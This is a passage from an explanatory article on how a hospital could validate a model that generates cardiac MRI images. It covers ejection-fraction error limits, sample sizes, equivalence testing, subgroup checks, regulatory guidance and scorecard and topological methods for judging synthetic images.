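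Even a 3-point error matters near a treatment cut-off. Given the spread of EFs in Seyfarth and colleagues' real data, a model whose EFs were 3 points too low would wrongly put about 6 percent of patients in the range for a defibrillator. A hospital planning to use the model for that decision would want a smaller margin.

For individual patients, 10 points is a sensible limit, since a fall of that size can lead doctors to interrupt cancer treatment. The table shows how often various methods come within 10 points. Dowsing and colleagues observed the ultrasound figure when experts read two scans of the same patient. The other figures assume bell-shaped distributions with the spreads that Seyfarth and colleagues and Davies and colleagues reported.

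| Method | Patients within 10 points |
|---|---|
| Repeat the end-diastolic frame | 1% |
| Give every patient the average EF | 44% |
| Second ultrasound scan, read by experts | 79% |
| Pass mark for the model | 90% |
| Second MRI scan, read by clinicians | 98% |

The pass mark of 90 percent is a judgement, set above what repeat ultrasound achieves and somewhat below what a second MRI scan achieves.

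The top two rows are trivial baselines, and the team should run both on its own test patients. The repeated frame is easy to beat on EF, but its similarity scores show how high a motionless heart can score. A model that predicts EF no better than the average EF does has learned nothing useful about the individual patient.

### Who measures, and how many patients

The best way to measure the ventricle here is to have a cardiologist outline it without knowing which images are real. With 200 patients and about ten slices each, the real and predicted end-systolic images require 4,000 outlines. At half a minute each, that is about 33 hours of work, which two cardiologists could share. The same cardiologist should trace both the real and predicted images for a patient, in mixed order and some weeks apart, so that differences in tracing style aren't mistaken for model errors. If neither cardiologist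 can find a ventricle in a predicted scan, that patient counts as a miss.

A team with less expert time could use a segmentation program that wasn't used to build the generator, and have cardiologists trace a sample. Choosing among several programs is difficult if nobody knows the true volumes. *Technique evaluates reliability of imaging measurements used in medical decision-making*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes a method developed there for ranking measuring tools by precision without the true values. The method accounts for the tendency of tools measuring the same thing to make related errors. The researchers tested it on three ways of measuring tracer uptake in simulated prostate cancer patients. In groups of 50 patients, it ranked the three correctly in 91 percent of trials and identified the most precise in 95 percent.

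The hospital needs more than precision, because a program that makes every end-systolic volume 20 millilitres too large can still be very precise. The ranking also comes from simulated patients, and a tool that is precise on real hearts may not be precise on generated ones.

The 10-point limit for individuals determines how many patients the team needs. Suppose the model's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points and no bias, so that about 95 percent of patients fall within the limit. To show that the true share is above 90 percent, the team needs at least 188 of 200 patients within the limit. This model would meet that requirement nearly nine times in ten, while a model with a true share of exactly 90 percent would meet it about 3 percent of the time. With 50 patients, even the first model would usually fail, because the sample is too small to rule out a true share of 90 percent or less.

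The unit of analysis is the patient, because treating the 2,000 or so predicted slices as independent could make the margin of error about three times too narrow. For statistics without a simple formula for the margin of error, the team can resample patients. *Downstream evaluation of synthetic AI-generated T1-weighted contrast-enhanced MR images* describes doing this to compare generated and real brain scans for grading tumours. The researchers drew patients at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the results 10,000 times to see how much they varied.

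### Two one-sided tests

In that brain tumour study, the researchers called a difference significant if its 95 percent confidence interval excluded zero. This test can show that two methods differ, but the hospital wants to show that they are close enough, and a non-significant difference may only mean that the team tested too few patients.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The team starts by assuming that the model's bias is at least as large as the margin, and the data have to rule that out. It does this with two one-sided tests, one against a bias of −3 or lower and one against a bias of +3 or higher:

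t₁ = (average error + 3) / SE

t₂ = (3 − average error) / SE

SE is the standard deviation of the errors divided by the square root of the number of patients. With 200 patients, both values must exceed about 1.65 for the team to declare equivalence at the 5 percent level. This is the same as requiring the 90 percent confidence interval for the average error to lie wholly between −3 and 3.

Suppose the team finds an average error of −1.4 points with a standard deviation of 5. The SE is 5 / √200, or 0.35, so t₁ is 4.5 and t₂ is 12.4, and the model passes. The confidence interval runs from −2.0 to −0.8. An ordinary significance test on the same data would correctly show that the average error differs from zero (p < 0.001), but the hospital asked whether the error is small enough to accept.

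The number of patients for this test is roughly

n = ((1.65 + 1.28) × SD / (margin − true bias))²

where 1.65 comes from the 5 percent level and 1.28 from wanting a 90 percent chance of passing. (The formula is for a bias that isn't close to zero. With none at all, 1.28 becomes 1.65, because the model can then fail on either side.) If the true bias is 1 point and the standard deviation is 5, the team needs 54 patients. If the true bias is 2 points, it needs about 215.

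The program that gives every patient the average EF has no bias, so with about 350 patients it would pass this test nine times in ten, although it comes within 10 points for fewer than half of them. The requirement for individual patients is also needed because it rules this program out.

A model can also pass overall while failing for one group of patients. Suppose 20 of the 200 patients have dilated cardiomyopathy, and the model's images make their weak hearts appear to pump better than they do, by 8 points on average with a standard deviation of 5. For everyone else, the model has no bias and a standard deviation of 4. The average error over all patients is only 0.8 points, and about 191 of 200 fall within 10 points, so the model passes both tests. But the error would exceed 10 points for about 7 of the 20 patients with dilated cardiomyopathy, whose treatment depends most on this measurement.

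The team should report the bias, its confidence interval and the number of misses for each disease group and each make of scanner, including at least one scanner that supplied no training data. It should also include images of each disease from several scanners. If all the dilated hearts came from one hospital, nobody could tell whether the disease or the scanner caused the errors.

Testing a small group of patients can reveal a problem with a model but can rarely show that the model is good enough. With 40 patients, the team could show that more than 90 percent fall within 10 points only if all 40 did, and even the good model would achieve that only about 15 percent of the time. A claim about one disease needs about 200 patients with that disease. With fewer, the honest course is to publish the group's results and leave that group out of the claim.

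### What regulators have published

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no pass mark for a plan like this, but it has published final guidance on software that measures things in images, such as software that calculates an EF. *Technical Performance Assessment of Quantitative Imaging in Radiological Device Premarket Submissions* (2022) covers the performance tests and the information for users that a company should include when it asks to market a device with such a function. FDA guidance makes recommendations that don't bind companies.

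In January 2025 the FDA published a draft of its more general guidance on medical AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which covers how to develop and manage an AI device over its whole life and what to submit for review. Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*, reported that the draft ran to 67 pages and included examples of documentation. The final version was still outstanding in February 2026, when an FDA list of planned guidance put it on the B-list, below the agency's top priorities.

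A third document, FDA's final guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is relevant to generators that developers keep retraining. It covers changes that a company plans in advance and describes in its original application. For the hospital's model, such a plan could commit the company to repeating the 200-patient test after each retraining, with the same margins.

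FDA is cautious about synthetic images. Its *Addressing the Limitations of Medical Data in AI* describes a research programme on the possibilities and limits of supplementing patient data with synthetic data. The agency also distributes T-SYNTH, a set of simulated breast images that developers can use to train programs or to compare them, for example across breast densities. In the T-SYNTH entry of its *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices*, FDA warns that the set "cannot fully replace real patient data" for evaluation.

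In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires any device with a measuring function to be accurate, precise and stable enough for its intended purpose, and requires the manufacturer to state the limits of the device's accuracy. The UK's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 include a similar rule from earlier EU law. Unlike the FDA's guidance, these rules are binding, but they don't specify a maximum error, and the manufacturer has to justify one for the purpose it claims.

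### The FDA researchers' scorecard

Some FDA staff have gone further in a paper published under their own names. *Beyond Fidelity* (Kahaki, Webber and colleagues, 2026) presents ScoreCard, free software for describing a set of synthetic images under seven headings. Two of them, congruence and coverage, compare synthetic images with real ones, much as the FID and coverage scores do. Completeness concerns the accompanying records, such as the patient's age, and consistency concerns whether those records are equally complete for different groups. Constraint concerns whether the images obey the rules of anatomy. Comprehension concerns the documentation, which a person judges, and compliance with the law is left to whoever provides the data.

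Constraint checks are the most useful for hearts. The score is the share of images that break at least one rule. Suppose the rules are that the ventricle must be smaller at end-systole than at end-diastole and that its wall must have no gaps. If 6 of 200 generated hearts break the first rule, 4 break the second and 2 of these break both, then 8 hearts fail and the rate is 4 percent. A plausible heart with the wrong ejection fraction for the patient would still pass.

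Kahaki and colleagues tried the software on tissue slides, mammograms and head CT. The synthetic tissue images resembled real ones fairly closely, but about 44 percent of the expected information about them was missing, compared with 12 percent for the real images. For head CT, the team simulated 1,000 contrast-enhanced scans from variations of one digital head. Before using them in a simulated trial, a researcher would want to know that their brightness values barely overlapped with those of real patients' scans (0.956 on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap).

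The mammograms show why the choice of reference matters. One set came from a GAN trained on about 10,000 Vietnamese images. *Knowledge-based anomaly detection for identifying network-induced shape artifacts* (2025) reports that its FID lay between 10 and 50, the usual range for synthetic mammograms. When Kahaki and colleagues compared the set with images from American patients, the overlap was only 0.41, where 1 means complete overlap. A set from a diffusion model trained on Swedish images reached 0.76. The sets differ in both population and type of generator, so the comparison can't show which caused the gap, but the result would matter to an American hospital either way.

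Outliers can distort this overlap measure. The software reduces each image to a point on a flat map, draws one boundary around the real points and another around the synthetic ones, and compares the two areas. A few odd synthetic images at the corners could stretch their boundary over the whole real range even if all the others sat in one small clump.

Kahaki and colleagues doubt that universal pass marks would make sense, because the meaning of each number depends on the type of scan, the features and the use. They are still studying whether the scores predict how well the images work in practice, and say the present results do not establish that any of the sets suits a particular clinical task. For the hospital's model, the scorecard could therefore supplement the 200-patient test but not replace it.

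### A topological test for imaging trials

In November 2026, a Virginia Tech-led team published a statistical method in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* for checking whether synthetic images can replace patients' images in trials of new scanners. Healthcare in Europe's *Building trust in AI-generated health data* (2026), which carries the university's announcement, says the method combines statistics with computational topology, which uses computers to study shape. The team tested it by comparing synthetic mammograms with real patients' data at different radiation doses. Yulia Gel, a statistician on the team, says the team wants such trials "to reach the same conclusions we would get with real people".

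The announcement doesn't name the topological tool. Persistent homology is a common one, and it tracks the connected pieces and holes in an image as a brightness threshold rises. In a crosswise MRI slice, the dark muscle of the left ventricle forms a ring around bright blood. As the threshold rises past the brightness of muscle, a ring with one hole appears, and the hole disappears once it passes the brightness of blood. If a generator leaves a gap in the wall, the hole never forms properly, which changes the output of persistent homology. A pixel average can miss this fault because the gap may be only a few pixels wide.

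In this simple form, persistent homology would miss the error in cavity size that changed the EF in the earlier example. A cavity with a radius of 13 pixels has one hole, just like a cavity with a radius of 12, and the hole appears and disappears at the same brightness. Versions that measure distances would respond to the error.

The announcement also gives no sample sizes or error rates, so the method is hard to judge. If it works like most tests that compare two samples, it assumes that the real and synthetic images are alike and looks for evidence against that. A poor generator could then pass because too few images were tested, and a trial planner would first need to set a margin for how much difference is acceptable. William & Mary's *Making medical images make sense* (2025) describes a related statistical project by GuanNan Wang and researchers at three other universities, who studied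 how closely synthetic medical images resemble real ones.

Even a good measure of resemblance doesn't directly test whether synthetic mammograms suit the use Gel says she wants. A synthetic set could differ from real mammograms in ways that don't affect which scanner performs better, or match them closely and still blur the small lesions on which the scanners' performance differs. To test whether the synthetic images give the right result, the team would have to compare a simulated trial with a trial in real patients, as the VICTRE researchers did. Gel's group is already talking to the FDA about adapting the method for reviewing devices before and after they reach the market.
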